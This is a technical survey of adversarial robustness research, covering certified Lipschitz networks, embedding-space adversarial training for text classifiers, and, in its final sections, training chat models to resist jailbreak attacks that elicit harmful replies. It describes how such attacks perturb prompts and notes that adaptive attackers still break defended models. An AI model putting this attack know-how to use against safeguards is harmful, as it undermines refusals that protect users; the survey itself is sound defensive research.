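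*Initial Query*, on Nicholas Carlini's website, includes a copy of the RobustBench table from 2024 or later. Its top CIFAR-10 entry at 8/255 is a 2023 network by Peng, Xu and colleagues, with 71.07% robust and 93.27% clean accuracy. That network also used 50 million generated images, and it beat the 70.69% network by less than half a point. RobustBench still accepts entries, so the current leader may score higher. On ImageNet at 4/255, the adversarially trained Swin Transformer in Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' 2024 comparison scored 56.12%, though larger networks may do better.

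Going from half a million extra photographs to 50 million generated images raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 11 points, though larger networks contributed some of that gain. If another hundredfold increase, to five billion images, brought the same gain, nearly a fifth of test images would still be vulnerable. This is a crude extrapolation from two results, but it gives an idea of how much data would be needed if nothing else improved.

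In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) study the limits more systematically, using scaling laws and human evaluation. A scaling law is a fitted curve that predicts a network's performance from quantities such as its size, the amount of training data and the computation used.

Human evaluation matters because a perfect score may not be a sensible target. Ross and Doshi-Velez's tests suggested that an attack sometimes changes what people see in an image as well as what the classifier predicts. This could happen at 8/255 even though CIFAR-10 classes are widely separated, because an attack could turn an unclear picture into one that people would label differently.

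### Changes that training did not cover

A score of 71% measures protection against ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, but other budgets allow changes that such training never includes. For instance, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change a single pixel value by 127 brightness levels instead of eight.

Robustness carries over to somewhat larger budgets of the same kind, as it did in Finlay and Oberman's network trained at 2/255. But the ImageNet networks that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained for 4/255 had almost no robustness left at 32/255.

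Protection against everyday image damage is a separate problem. Yang, Khanna and colleagues tested it with noisy mixup, which extends mixup by also blending photographs with pure noise and giving the noise its own class, "none". The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent for ResNet-18 networks. The corrupted images contain 15 kinds of damage, including blur, weather effects such as fog, and digital artefacts. The transferred attack uses perturbations made for another network at 8/255.

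| Training method | Clean | Corrupted images | Transferred attack | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 96.0 | 78.5 | 46.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| Noisy mixup | 94.4 | 83.6 | 78.0 | 25.7 | 11.7 |

The network trained with noisy mixup did well on corrupted images and on perturbations made for another network, but PGD at 8/255 still fooled it on 88% of images. Neither network had trained on adversarial examples, so the comparison doesn't show how well adversarial training handles corruption, but it suggests that a good score on one kind of change is a poor guide to performance on another. Wu and colleagues give a similar caution about their own results, because attackers of a deployed system need not keep to the ℓp budgets that researchers use.

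### The exponential-misalignment argument

Robust accuracy measures performance only on real images and images very close to them. In a March 2026 preprint, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli examine the other images that a network would assign to a class. They define the perceptual manifold of a class such as "cat" as the set of all possible images to which the network gives a "cat" probability above 0.9.

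To sample this set, their program starts with an image of random pixel values and follows the gradient that raises the "cat" probability until it passes 0.9. It repeats this from many starting images and then measures how the results vary. The main measure is the participation ratio,

(Σ λ_j)² / Σ λ_j²

where the λ_j are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the rest, the ratio is 10.

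The participation ratio is about 10 for the real CIFAR-10 images of a class. For a normally trained WideResNet with no robustness, it is about 3,060, out of the 3,072 dimensions of image space. Salvatore and colleagues call this difference exponential misalignment, because the volume of a region typically grows exponentially with its dimension. They argue that an ordinary network's "cat" region fills so much of image space that every picture of a dog or a truck lies close to it.

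They then examined 18 CIFAR-10 networks with a wide range of robust accuracies. More robust networks tended to have lower participation ratios, although none had been trained to reduce them. For the most robust networks, including those trained on generated images, the ratio averaged about 250. A second measure, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 150, compared with about 24 for real images.

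Most of the samples looked like noise, even those from a network with 43% robust accuracy. Peng and colleagues' network, which had 71% robust accuracy, produced recognisable images only for horse, dog and deer, the classes whose regions had the lowest dimension. Thus even one of the best networks on the leaderboard can be over 90% confident that an image belongs to a class when people see only noise.

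The pattern was the same on ImageNet. A standard ResNet-50 had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for real images, and the ratio fell as robustness rose. Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model trained on a massive dataset to match images with text. Its ratio exceeded 135,000 both for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters. More data evidently doesn't shrink these regions when training includes no adversarial examples.

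The measurements are stronger evidence for a correlation than for the proposed cause. Each region strictly has all 3,072 dimensions, because a small enough change to any image in it keeps the probability above 0.9. The participation ratio describes only the spread of the samples, and the starting images already have a ratio near 3,072 because their pixels vary independently. Very small changes to these images are enough to make a fragile network confident, so the finished samples are still almost pure noise and their ratio stays near 3,072. The measured dimension and the distance from noise to the region are therefore not independent evidence.

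The fixed threshold of 0.9 may add to the effect. Even when robust networks classify a test image correctly, they usually give the correct class a probability of only 60% to 70%, so their 90% region contains much more extreme images than an ordinary network's.

Salvatore and colleagues support the causal claim with a model in which the region is a randomly positioned ellipsoid. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 when its dimension is low to about 50 when it has all 3,072 dimensions. This trend fits the claim, but a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, about four times the longest change that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows. The model explains why larger regions are closer, but it doesn't explain why an error lies within so small a budget.

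Robustness also doesn't logically require low-dimensional regions. A two-class linear classifier whose boundary lies far from every real image is robust, even though each class takes up about half of image space. The title's claim that solving adversarial examples *requires* solving this misalignment is therefore a hypothesis about neural networks and natural images. The results from the 18 networks support it but can't prove it.

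If the hypothesis is right, more data and larger networks help but still leave a large gap. The participation ratio fell by a factor of about 12 between the ordinary network and the most robust ones, and it would have to fall by another factor of 25 to match real images. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that generated images help by bringing the network's regions closer to the real distribution. They also think new methods could reduce the dimension directly, since it can change with training. None of the 18 networks was trained with that aim, so they don't test the idea.

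## Training with a provable bound on the slope

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robustness. Proving a lower bound requires a limit on the slope at every possible input, whereas a gradient penalty measures the slope only at the training images. This limit is the Lipschitz constant of the logits. Together with the network's output for an image, it gives a distance within which no change to the image can alter the predicted class, and calculating that distance doesn't require running an attack.

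### From a margin to a safe radius

Suppose that the vector of logits z(x) has Lipschitz constant L in the Euclidean norm, so that

‖z(x + δ) − z(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂

for every input x and every change δ. Let m be the margin, the highest logit minus the second highest. To change the answer, an attacker has to close this gap by lowering the top logit, raising a rival, or both. If δ lowers the first by a and raises the second by b, then a² + b² can't exceed L²‖δ‖₂². The sum a + b is therefore at most √2 L‖δ‖₂, which it reaches when a and b are equal. No change shorter than

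m / (√2 L)

can alter the prediction, as Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, prove. With a margin of 0.5 and L = 1, this radius is about 0.35. Tests of certified networks on CIFAR-10 usually use an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, or about 0.14, for which a margin of 0.2 is enough.

The formula resembles Jakubovitz and Giryes's estimate of the distance to the boundary, but their estimate used only the slope at x. Rescaling the logits doesn't change the result either, because m and L scale by the same factor.

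Even a large margin guarantees no particular distance to the decision boundary unless L is known. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but the decision boundary is only about 0.07 away. A network with L = 1 has a margin of just 0.34, but its certified radius is about 0.24, so the boundary is at least that far away.

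Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and whose safe radius is at least ε. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy.

### Bounding the slope layer by layer

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, so developers settle for an upper bound. A network is a chain of layers, and the most that a chain can amplify a change is the product of what each layer can do:

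L ≤ L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K

For a linear layer, including a convolution, the Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector. A rectified linear unit has a constant of 1. When a network adds the outputs of two branches, the constant of the result is bounded by the sum of the branches' constants.

Power iteration, which virtual adversarial training applies to a Hessian, also gives a layer's spectral norm if each round applies the layer and then its transpose to a vector. Weights change little between updates, so one round per batch is enough when it starts from the previous batch's result. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimate that this adds about as much computation as one more image in the batch.

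The product of the layers' norms is often far too high a bound because it multiplies the largest stretch of each layer, even when no single change is stretched that much by every layer. Suppose one layer doubles horizontal changes and halves vertical ones, and the next does the reverse. Together they leave every change as it was, but the product of their norms is 4. For ten such pairs in a row, the bound is about a million, while the true Lipschitz constant is still 1.

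On a small network that Tsuzuku and colleagues trained normally, the bound was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find. When they used the bound in training, this ratio fell to 1.4 and the median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02. The new radius is slightly larger than the typical change DeepFool used to fool the normally trained network.

### Putting the bound into the loss

Tsuzuku and colleagues' method, Lipschitz-margin training, needs only a small change to the ordinary loss. The developer chooses a target radius c. For each batch, the training program does the following:

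1. It computes the logits and the current bound L.
2. It adds √2 cL to every logit except the correct one.
3. It computes the usual loss from the altered logits and updates the weights, taking into account that L depends on them too.

The loss is low only if the correct class still has the highest score with this handicap, so training has to widen the margins or reduce the slope. If c is too large, a network that gives the same output for every image minimizes the loss.

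On SVHN, a 16-layer network trained this way had 55.1% accuracy under a Carlini–Wagner attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, compared with 21.0% for a network trained with weight decay. Clean accuracy fell from 98.3% to 96.4%. The certificates were much weaker than the attack results, with a reported median radius of only 0.029.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, add an extra output to the network that means "cannot certify". If the network's top class is j, the extra logit is

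max over i ≠ j of (z_i + εK_ij)

where K_ij is an upper bound on the slope of z_j − z_i. When the extra logit is the highest, the network declines to answer. Otherwise, no change of length up to ε can alter its answer. The extra class is never the correct label, so ordinary training penalises every image that the network can't certify. Lipschitz-margin training handicaps the correct class against all the others, including those whose boundaries are far away, whereas the extra logit depends only on the closest rival.

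Leino and colleagues got better results with a loss modelled on TRADES. Their loss compares the network's predictions with and without the extra output. TRADES uses an attack to estimate the worst change in the predictions, so it tends to underestimate that change, whereas the bound never does.

Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be compared directly for Leino and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, because both were measured at the same ℓ2 budget of 36/255. The network had 77.0% clean accuracy, 69.2% accuracy under PGD and 58.4% certified accuracy, so its true robust accuracy is between 58.4% and 69.2%. Much of that gap exists because the bound on the slope is loose. The bound was 15.8, while a search for steep places found a slope of 11.0. Leino and colleagues calculate that certified accuracy would be about 64% if 11.0 were the true maximum slope.

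Certifying the whole test set took 0.4 seconds. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of each image and takes a vote. It certified 64.2% of images but took more than ten hours, and its guarantees hold only with high probability.

### The strongest certified networks

Later designs fix L at 1 instead of estimating it. They are built mainly from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. Since each of these layers preserves the length of every vector, the product of their norms is exactly 1 and no longer overstates how much the linear layers together can stretch a vector.

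Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training is difficult because an ordinary gradient step makes them no longer orthogonal. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, multiply each matrix by a small rotation instead of adding a correction to it. They compute the rotation approximately and, once per epoch, replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. They also prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves length only if it shifts the image, with or without a change of sign, so their network replaces ordinary convolutions with shifts and orthogonal mixing of the channels. Their activation function takes the absolute value of some signals and leaves the rest unchanged.

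The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in per cent, with certified accuracy at three ℓ2 budgets. BRONet is a 2025 network by Bo-Han Lai and colleagues, and AOL is a 2022 design by Bernd Prach and Christoph Lampert.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 | No | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | 68 | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
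| LipNeXt | 64 | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | 68 | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 512 | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Certified accuracy at 36/255 has risen by 23 points since Leino and colleagues' network, and clean accuracy by almost 16. A good part of this gain comes from generated images, as in adversarial training. At similar size and without extra data, LipNeXt is barely ahead of BRONet at the smallest budget but leads by 3.4 points at the largest.

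The 81.7% is not comparable with the best robust accuracy from adversarial training on CIFAR-10, which Brau and colleagues put at 74%, because the usual test of adversarially trained networks allows much larger changes. That test allows ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, which can have a Euclidean length of 1.74, about 12 times 36/255. An ℓ2 certificate of 36/255 covers ℓ∞ changes only up to 0.65/255, less than one brightness level per pixel value. Even RobustBench's ℓ2 limit of 0.5 is larger than any in the table.

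On ImageNet, a LipNeXt network with two billion parameters had 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a budget of 36/255. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for a budget of 1, and it had 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy.

### Why certificates cost accuracy

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) show in *Pay attention to your loss* that, contrary to a common explanation, a classifier with a limited slope can represent complicated decision boundaries. Dividing the logits of any ordinary network with Lipschitz constant L by L gives a network with a constant of 1 that classifies every input the same way. They also trained a network with a slope limit of 1 to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, a task that requires memorising the training set.

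They blame the loss instead. For a two-class network with a single logit f and labels y of +1 or −1, the cross-entropy loss with temperature τ is

log(1 + exp(−τ y f(x)))

and the certified radius is simply |f(x)|. Most software sets τ to 1. A correctly classified image with a radius of 0.35 then has a loss of 0.53, not much better than the 0.69 for a coin toss. An ordinary network can reduce this by scaling up its logits, but a network with a fixed slope can't.

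The temperature also determines how much each image influences training. With τ = 1, the loss has a slope of 0.41 with respect to f at that image, which is already classified correctly, and 0.59 at an image that is wrong by the same amount. Both affect the weights almost equally, so widening the margin on correctly classified images reduces the loss nearly as much as correcting mistakes. With τ = 20, the correctly classified image has almost no influence, and training concentrates on the mistakes.

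Béthune and colleagues prove that, as τ approaches zero, training maximises the average certified radius, counting radii on misclassified images as negative. The resulting classifier can be barely more accurate than guessing, even when the classes don't overlap. As τ grows, training favours accuracy, and the network behaves more like an unconstrained one. A small network with a slope limit of 1 reached 88.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained with a well-chosen loss.

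This shows which boundaries are possible, but not how large the certificates can be. If g has a margin of 10 and a constant of one million, the rescaled network has a certified radius of 0.000007. A useful certificate needs a boundary that is far from the image and a margin that shrinks at close to the maximum rate all the way from the image to the boundary. Béthune and colleagues prove that, for essentially any two-class boundary, the signed distance to the boundary has a slope of 1 and gives a margin that shrinks at this rate. Writing down that function requires already knowing the best boundary, and training may not find a good approximation.

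The LipNeXt results suggest that certified accuracy now depends heavily on network size and training data. Quadrupling the parameters without extra data raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 by 2.6 points, a drop that Hu and colleagues attribute to robust overfitting. Adding generated images to the larger network's training set raised its certified accuracy at that radius from 43.3% to 54.9%. According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert found that doubling the training set adds about five points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, so each further gain of that size requires doubling the data again.

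Developers of certified networks also can't simply adopt the architectures that work best elsewhere. Standard attention layers, the core of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### What a certificate does not cover

A certificate guarantees that a network's answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. If a network confidently classifies a truck as a ship, the certificate only ensures that it will classify slightly altered versions of the picture as ships too. Certified accuracy excludes such errors because the test images have labels, but a deployed network has no labels to check against. The guarantee also doesn't cover changes larger than the stated radius. Even a small rotation or shift of the whole picture can exceed that radius, because it can move the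 image a large Euclidean distance in pixel space.

The proof also depends on L being a true upper bound. Power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping early underestimates the slope and overestimates the safe radius. If the estimate were 1% too low in each of 32 layers, the product would be 28% too low and every radius 38% too large. Leino and colleagues accept rough estimates during training but say the iteration must run to convergence before anyone relies on the certificates.

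Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, object that the method Leino and colleagues use to compute the bounds is not guaranteed to be sound. Their replacement, written in Dafny, a programming language that supports machine-checked proofs, computes sound bounds after training. Brau and colleagues describe one of the demonstrations by Tobler's group, in which Leino's program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58 even though adversarial examples existed within that distance.

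Rounding errors are another risk, because the theorem assumes exact arithmetic. LipNeXt trains in 16-bit arithmetic with approximate rotations, which saves a lot of computation but means that its Lipschitz constant is only approximately 1.

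## Smoothing language models in embedding space

Every method so far relies on changing an input slightly. This works for images because a pixel's brightness can change in small steps, but a word can't change gradually into another word. A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its first layer replaces each token with an embedding, a learned vector of numbers. The computation after that layer is continuous, so a training program can perturb the embeddings, or activations deeper in the network, with the same gradient steps used on pixels.

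A slightly perturbed embedding usually matches no token, so nobody could produce it by typing. Replacing one word with another may move the embedding much farther than the perturbation budget allows. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) argue in *FreeLB* that an attacker who can perturb embeddings is strictly stronger than one who can only change text, because embeddings allow changes that text does not. This holds only if the budget is large enough to reach the substitute words' embeddings. With a smaller budget, robustness to one attacker implies little about robustness to the other.

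### Perturbed embeddings as an aid to accuracy

The first researchers to train text classifiers this way did not claim to be defending them. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, moved the embeddings of a whole text by

r = ε g / ‖g‖₂

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to those embeddings. They also tried virtual adversarial training, which needs no labels. A network could make any fixed perturbation insignificant by learning very long embeddings, much as it can hide a slope by rescaling its logits. They therefore normalised the embeddings to have a variance of 1.

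On IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled as positive or negative, virtual adversarial training cut the error rate from 7.39% to 5.91%. Random perturbations helped less than any of the adversarial versions. Miyato and colleagues say the method is not a defence against attacks, because the perturbed embeddings don't correspond to any words and an attacker presumably can't reach the embedding layer.

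Limiting the perturbation to ε = 5 for the whole review worked very well, although this is small compared with the typical distance between words. The embeddings had 256 components, each with a variance of 1, so two words picked at random from the reviews would be about √(2 × 256), or 23, apart. Even if the whole perturbation were applied to one word, it would move that word less than a quarter of that distance. Synonyms are probably closer together, but so are some opposites. In the network without adversarial training, "bad" was among the ten nearest neighbours of "good", since the two words fit into the same sentences. A limit large enough to reach every synonym might therefore also reach words that reverse the review's correct label.

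FreeLB applies the idea to BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that developers first train on large amounts of text and then fine-tune for a particular task. Each of PGD's K attack steps already needs a backward pass, which can supply the weight gradient at almost no extra cost. Instead of using only the final perturbation, FreeLB averages the weight gradients from K points along the attack's path and makes one update, which approximately minimises

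(1/K) Σ ℓ(X + δ_t), for t = 0 to K − 1

where X is the text's embeddings and δ_t is the perturbation after t steps.

On GLUE, a benchmark of nine language-understanding tasks, FreeLB raised the overall score of BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of RoBERTa-large from 88.5 to 88.8. These are gains in ordinary accuracy, which Zhu and colleagues said they aimed to improve. On images, adversarial training usually lowers ordinary accuracy.

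They also measured smoothness directly, using 2,000 PGD steps to find the largest rise in loss near each example. The table gives each network's median rise and ordinary score on three GLUE tasks. In RTE, the network judges whether one passage implies another; in CoLA, whether a sentence is grammatical; and in MRPC, whether two sentences mean the same thing.

| Training method | RTE, loss rise (×10⁻⁴) | RTE, score | CoLA, loss rise (×10⁻⁴) | CoLA, score | MRPC, loss rise (×10⁻⁴) | MRPC, score |
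|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.1 | 86.69 | 6.1 | 69.91 | 102 | 91.67 |
| PGD | 4.7 | 87.41 | 128.2 | 70.84 | 57 | 91.17 |
| FreeLB | 3.0 | 89.21 | 1.4 | 71.40 | 36 | 91.17 |

FreeLB gave the smoothest network on all three tasks. But smoothness was a poor predictor of even ordinary accuracy. On CoLA, the PGD-trained network was about 20 times rougher than the ordinary one but scored higher, and on MRPC the ordinary network was the roughest and scored best. All the increases in loss were tiny compared with the loss of 0.69 needed for an error, partly because the test used only examples that every network classified correctly and chose a radius for each example within which a reference network made no mistakes.

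### SMART's smoothness term

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, penalise changes in the predictions instead of training on the perturbed embeddings with the correct label. For classification, their smoothness term is the average over the training examples of

max [KL(p(x) ‖ p(x̃)) + KL(p(x̃) ‖ p(x))], with ‖x̃ − x‖_∞ ≤ ε

where x now stands for the embeddings. This is the penalty from TRADES, made symmetric. SMART adds a second penalty that keeps the network's predictions close to those of a running average of its earlier weights, so that fine-tuning on a small dataset doesn't change the model too abruptly.

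The gains were largest on tasks with little training data. On RTE, which has about 2,500 training examples, SMART raised BERT-base from 63.5% to 71.2% and RoBERTa-large from 86.6% to 92.0%. On MNLI, a similar task with 393,000 examples, BERT-base gained only 1.1 points.

The improvement did not come from the smoothness term alone. On RTE, BERT-base reached 70.8% without the smoothness term and 71.2% without the second penalty, so either one alone produced nearly the whole gain. The smoothness term mattered more on MNLI, where removing it eliminated 0.8 of the 1.1 points gained.

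The perturbations were also tiny, limited to ε = 10⁻⁵ in each component of an embedding. For the penalty to reach even 0.01 in a two-class network at p = 0.5, the logit would have to change by 0.2, which requires a gradient with an ℓ1 norm of 20,000. At that scale SMART in effect penalizes the slope at the training example, and replacing one word with another changes the embedding by far more than the limit allows.

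Jiang and colleagues offer results on ANLI, a dataset of questions people wrote to fool language models, as evidence of robustness. When trained on ANLI alone, RoBERTa-large scored 51.9% with ordinary fine-tuning and 56.9% with SMART. But these are new, difficult questions, not slightly altered versions of easy ones, so a model that simply understood language better would also improve on them.

### When the words themselves change

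*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) provides a closer test by applying 14 kinds of attack to GLUE examples. Around 90% of the automatically generated examples either changed the original meaning or misled human annotators, so the researchers filtered them heavily. The table shows average scores in per cent. The last column averages the results for five kinds of word-level change, such as typing errors and synonyms.

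| Model | GLUE | Adversarial GLUE | Word-level changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 85.8 | 33.7 | 39.8 |
| BERT with SMART | 85.7 | 30.3 | 39.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 91.4 | 50.2 | 56.0 |
| RoBERTa with SMART | 92.6 | 53.7 | 62.0 |
| RoBERTa with FreeLB | 92.3 | 50.5 | 52.3 |
| DeBERTa-large | 92.7 | 60.9 | 67.2 |

SMART raised RoBERTa's score on word-level changes by six points but did not help BERT. FreeLB lowered RoBERTa's score on the same changes by nearly four points, and its overall score kept pace only because it did much better on some of the human-written examples. Switching to DeBERTa, a different pre-trained model, without any smoothing helped more than either method.

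*Adversarial GLUE* is a fixed set of examples that Wang and colleagues made by attacking ordinary BERT and RoBERTa models. An attacker who could query the smoothed models would probably find more errors. How robust FreeLB appears also depends on the test, since *InfoBERT* (2020) reports that FreeLB improves robustness by a large margin on the adversarial datasets used in that paper.

The attacks in *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) do adapt to each model. They query it repeatedly to find substitutions that change its answer, within limits on the number of queries, the share of words altered and the change in meaning. The table gives the percentage accuracy of BERT classifiers on AG News (short news items) and IMDB under two of the three attacks.

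| Training method | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, clean | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| PGD | 94.7 | 24.8 | 39.4 | 93.2 | 26.0 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 39.9 |

FreeLB++, Li and colleagues' variant of FreeLB, removes the limit on the perturbation's size and takes more steps, up to 30. It adds at least 15 points to FreeLB's accuracy in three of the four attack columns without lowering clean accuracy. That fits the idea that small perturbations give little protection because they never reach the embeddings of other words. Too many steps eventually hurt, which Li and colleagues attribute to training on embeddings that no longer resemble the original text.

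Some of that lead may come from a weak baseline. Li and colleagues describe a budget of 0.01 as typical for FreeLB, but *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) gives the original settings as 0.15 to 0.6. Increasing the budget from 0.01 to 0.1 raised FreeLB's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News from 30.5% to 36.1%, and a budget of 1 raised it to 45.8%, but the larger budgets did not help under BERT-Attack.

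In the same study, Li and colleagues found an effect in text similar to gradient masking. One defence, SAFER, classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and combines the results. Its accuracy under the TextFooler attack was 31.8% when it averaged the copies' logits, but 78.6% when it took a majority vote. With voting, the score barely changes as the attack alters the text, so the attack has little to guide it. Li and colleagues therefore recommend averaging the logits for fair comparisons.

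### Chat models that refuse harmful requests

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for wordings that get an answer anyway. Adversarial training would have to search for such wordings throughout training, which takes a lot of computation because text can't be changed in small gradient steps. R2D2, an earlier method by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, did this and improved robustness, but it was very computationally intensive.

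Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, perturb the embeddings of the prompt instead. Each training example consists of a harmful prompt x, a refusal y and a harmful reply ŷ. The attack takes ten gradient steps to find a perturbation δ that makes ŷ more likely, with a separate limit on the change to each token's embedding. Their first algorithm, CAT, then minimises

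−log f(y | x + δ) + log f(ŷ | x + δ) − log f(y_u | x_u)

where f is the probability that the model gives a reply. The first term makes the refusal more likely and the second makes the harmful reply less likely. The third trains the model on ordinary conversations (x_u, y_u), because a model can satisfy the first two by refusing everything.

The second algorithm, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model with its original version f₀, which sees the unperturbed prompt, and minimises

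[h − 1/(2β)]², where h = log [f(y | x + δ) / f₀(y | x)] − log [f(ŷ | x + δ) / f₀(ŷ | x)]

h measures how much training has increased the model's preference for the refusal over the harmful reply. The loss has a finite target for h, set by β, so minimizing the loss does not require increasing that preference without limit.

Generating one adversarial example took about 128 times less computation than with R2D2, and the whole training run took 299 times less. Xhonneux and colleagues tested five models with two to seven billion parameters and report that the models resisted attacks made of real text substantially better, and that in the best cases no attack succeeded. They used only 40 harmful requests, so even when every attack failed, the true success rate could be as high as about 7%.

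They also found a flaw in earlier tests of usefulness, which used the model's usual chat format for harmful requests but not for ordinary questions. When both kinds of prompt used the format, the R2D2 model often refused harmless requests that resembled harmful ones only in their grammar. Models trained with CAT and CAPO refused far fewer of them.

### Perturbing the internal activations

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, add perturbations deeper in the network. They reason that inner layers represent more abstract features, so training there might remove a harmful behaviour more thoroughly. They perturb the activations between layers at four evenly spaced depths, each with its own ℓ2 limit, and only at the prompt's token positions. They search for the perturbations that make the harmful reply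 most likely, and train the model to refuse despite them.

The table shows results for Llama-3-8B as percentages. MMLU tests general knowledge. Attack success covers six tests, one of which is a direct harmful request. The last row combines refusal training with perturbations of both the embeddings and the inner layers.

| Training method | MMLU | Harmless requests answered | Attack success, average | Attack success, highest |
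|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.8 | 100.0 | 19.6 | 48.8 |
| Refusal training | 63.9 | 100.0 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Refusal training with perturbations | 61.3 | 99.8 | 1.8 | 6.8 |

Plain refusal training accounts for most of the drop in harmful replies, and the perturbations remove more than two thirds of the remaining harmful replies. They lower the MMLU score by two and a half points but cause almost no needless refusals. The experiment includes no results for perturbed embeddings alone, so it doesn't show how much perturbing the inner layers contributed on this model. Training with the perturbations took nine times as much computation as refusal training. On Llama-2, the same method needed over 700 times fewer passes through the network than R2D2.

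Gradient-based attacks could be succeeding less often partly because smoother models provide less useful gradients. That can't be the whole explanation, because the success rate of one attack that uses no gradients also fell, from 14.3% after refusal training to 3.3% with perturbations.

Aiming the perturbations at a specific harmful reply seems to have helped. Perturbations that only discouraged the right reply worked about as well against some attacks and much worse against others. By contrast, attacks aimed at a single wrong class were a suspected cause of logit pairing's failure on images.

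### Attackers who adapt

A low attack success rate on a fixed set of tests doesn't mean that an attack designed for the particular model would fail. Sheshadri and colleagues managed to break their Llama-3 model by hand, though they found it relatively hard. Xhonneux and colleagues note that adaptive attacks had already succeeded nearly every time on widely used models.

More recent work has tried to bring training closer to real text. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, a 2025 method that improves results by adding some attacks made of actual tokens to continuous training, with a similar running time. It also cites evidence that training against short adversarial additions to a prompt can protect against much longer ones. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers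 a theoretical explanation of why training on perturbed embeddings helps against adversarial text.

Protection against new kinds of attack is harder to establish. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* (2026) concludes that adversarial training strengthens models against the types of attack used in training. It adds that penalizing the embedding gradient usually takes less computation but can be less effective against targeted attacks. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) combines several training methods for models that rank or grade text, and explicitly evaluates transfer to other attacks. None of this work has been confirmed in the way AutoAttack confirmed adversarial training on images. The chat-model results are good evidence of resistance to known attacks, but they offer little evidence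 about how the models would fare against an attacker who studies the defence.

### Did smoothness predict robustness to text?

A smoother loss is only loosely related to adversarial robustness. Both were measured on only one task, RTE, where FreeLB made the loss smoother and raised RoBERTa's *Adversarial GLUE* score from 45% to 62%. But on MNLI and paraphrase detection, FreeLB lowered the adversarial scores by 11 to 19 points, and across tasks it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning under word-level changes.

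The size of the perturbations and what the model learned to do with them seem to have mattered more than smoothness. SMART allowed only tiny perturbations and gave inconsistent protection, while FreeLB++ did much better under most attacks by allowing larger ones. The chat models improved most clearly, but their training also included explicit examples of what to refuse. None of these studies measured both smoothness and resistance to adaptive text attacks across the same range of models, which would be needed to separate the two.
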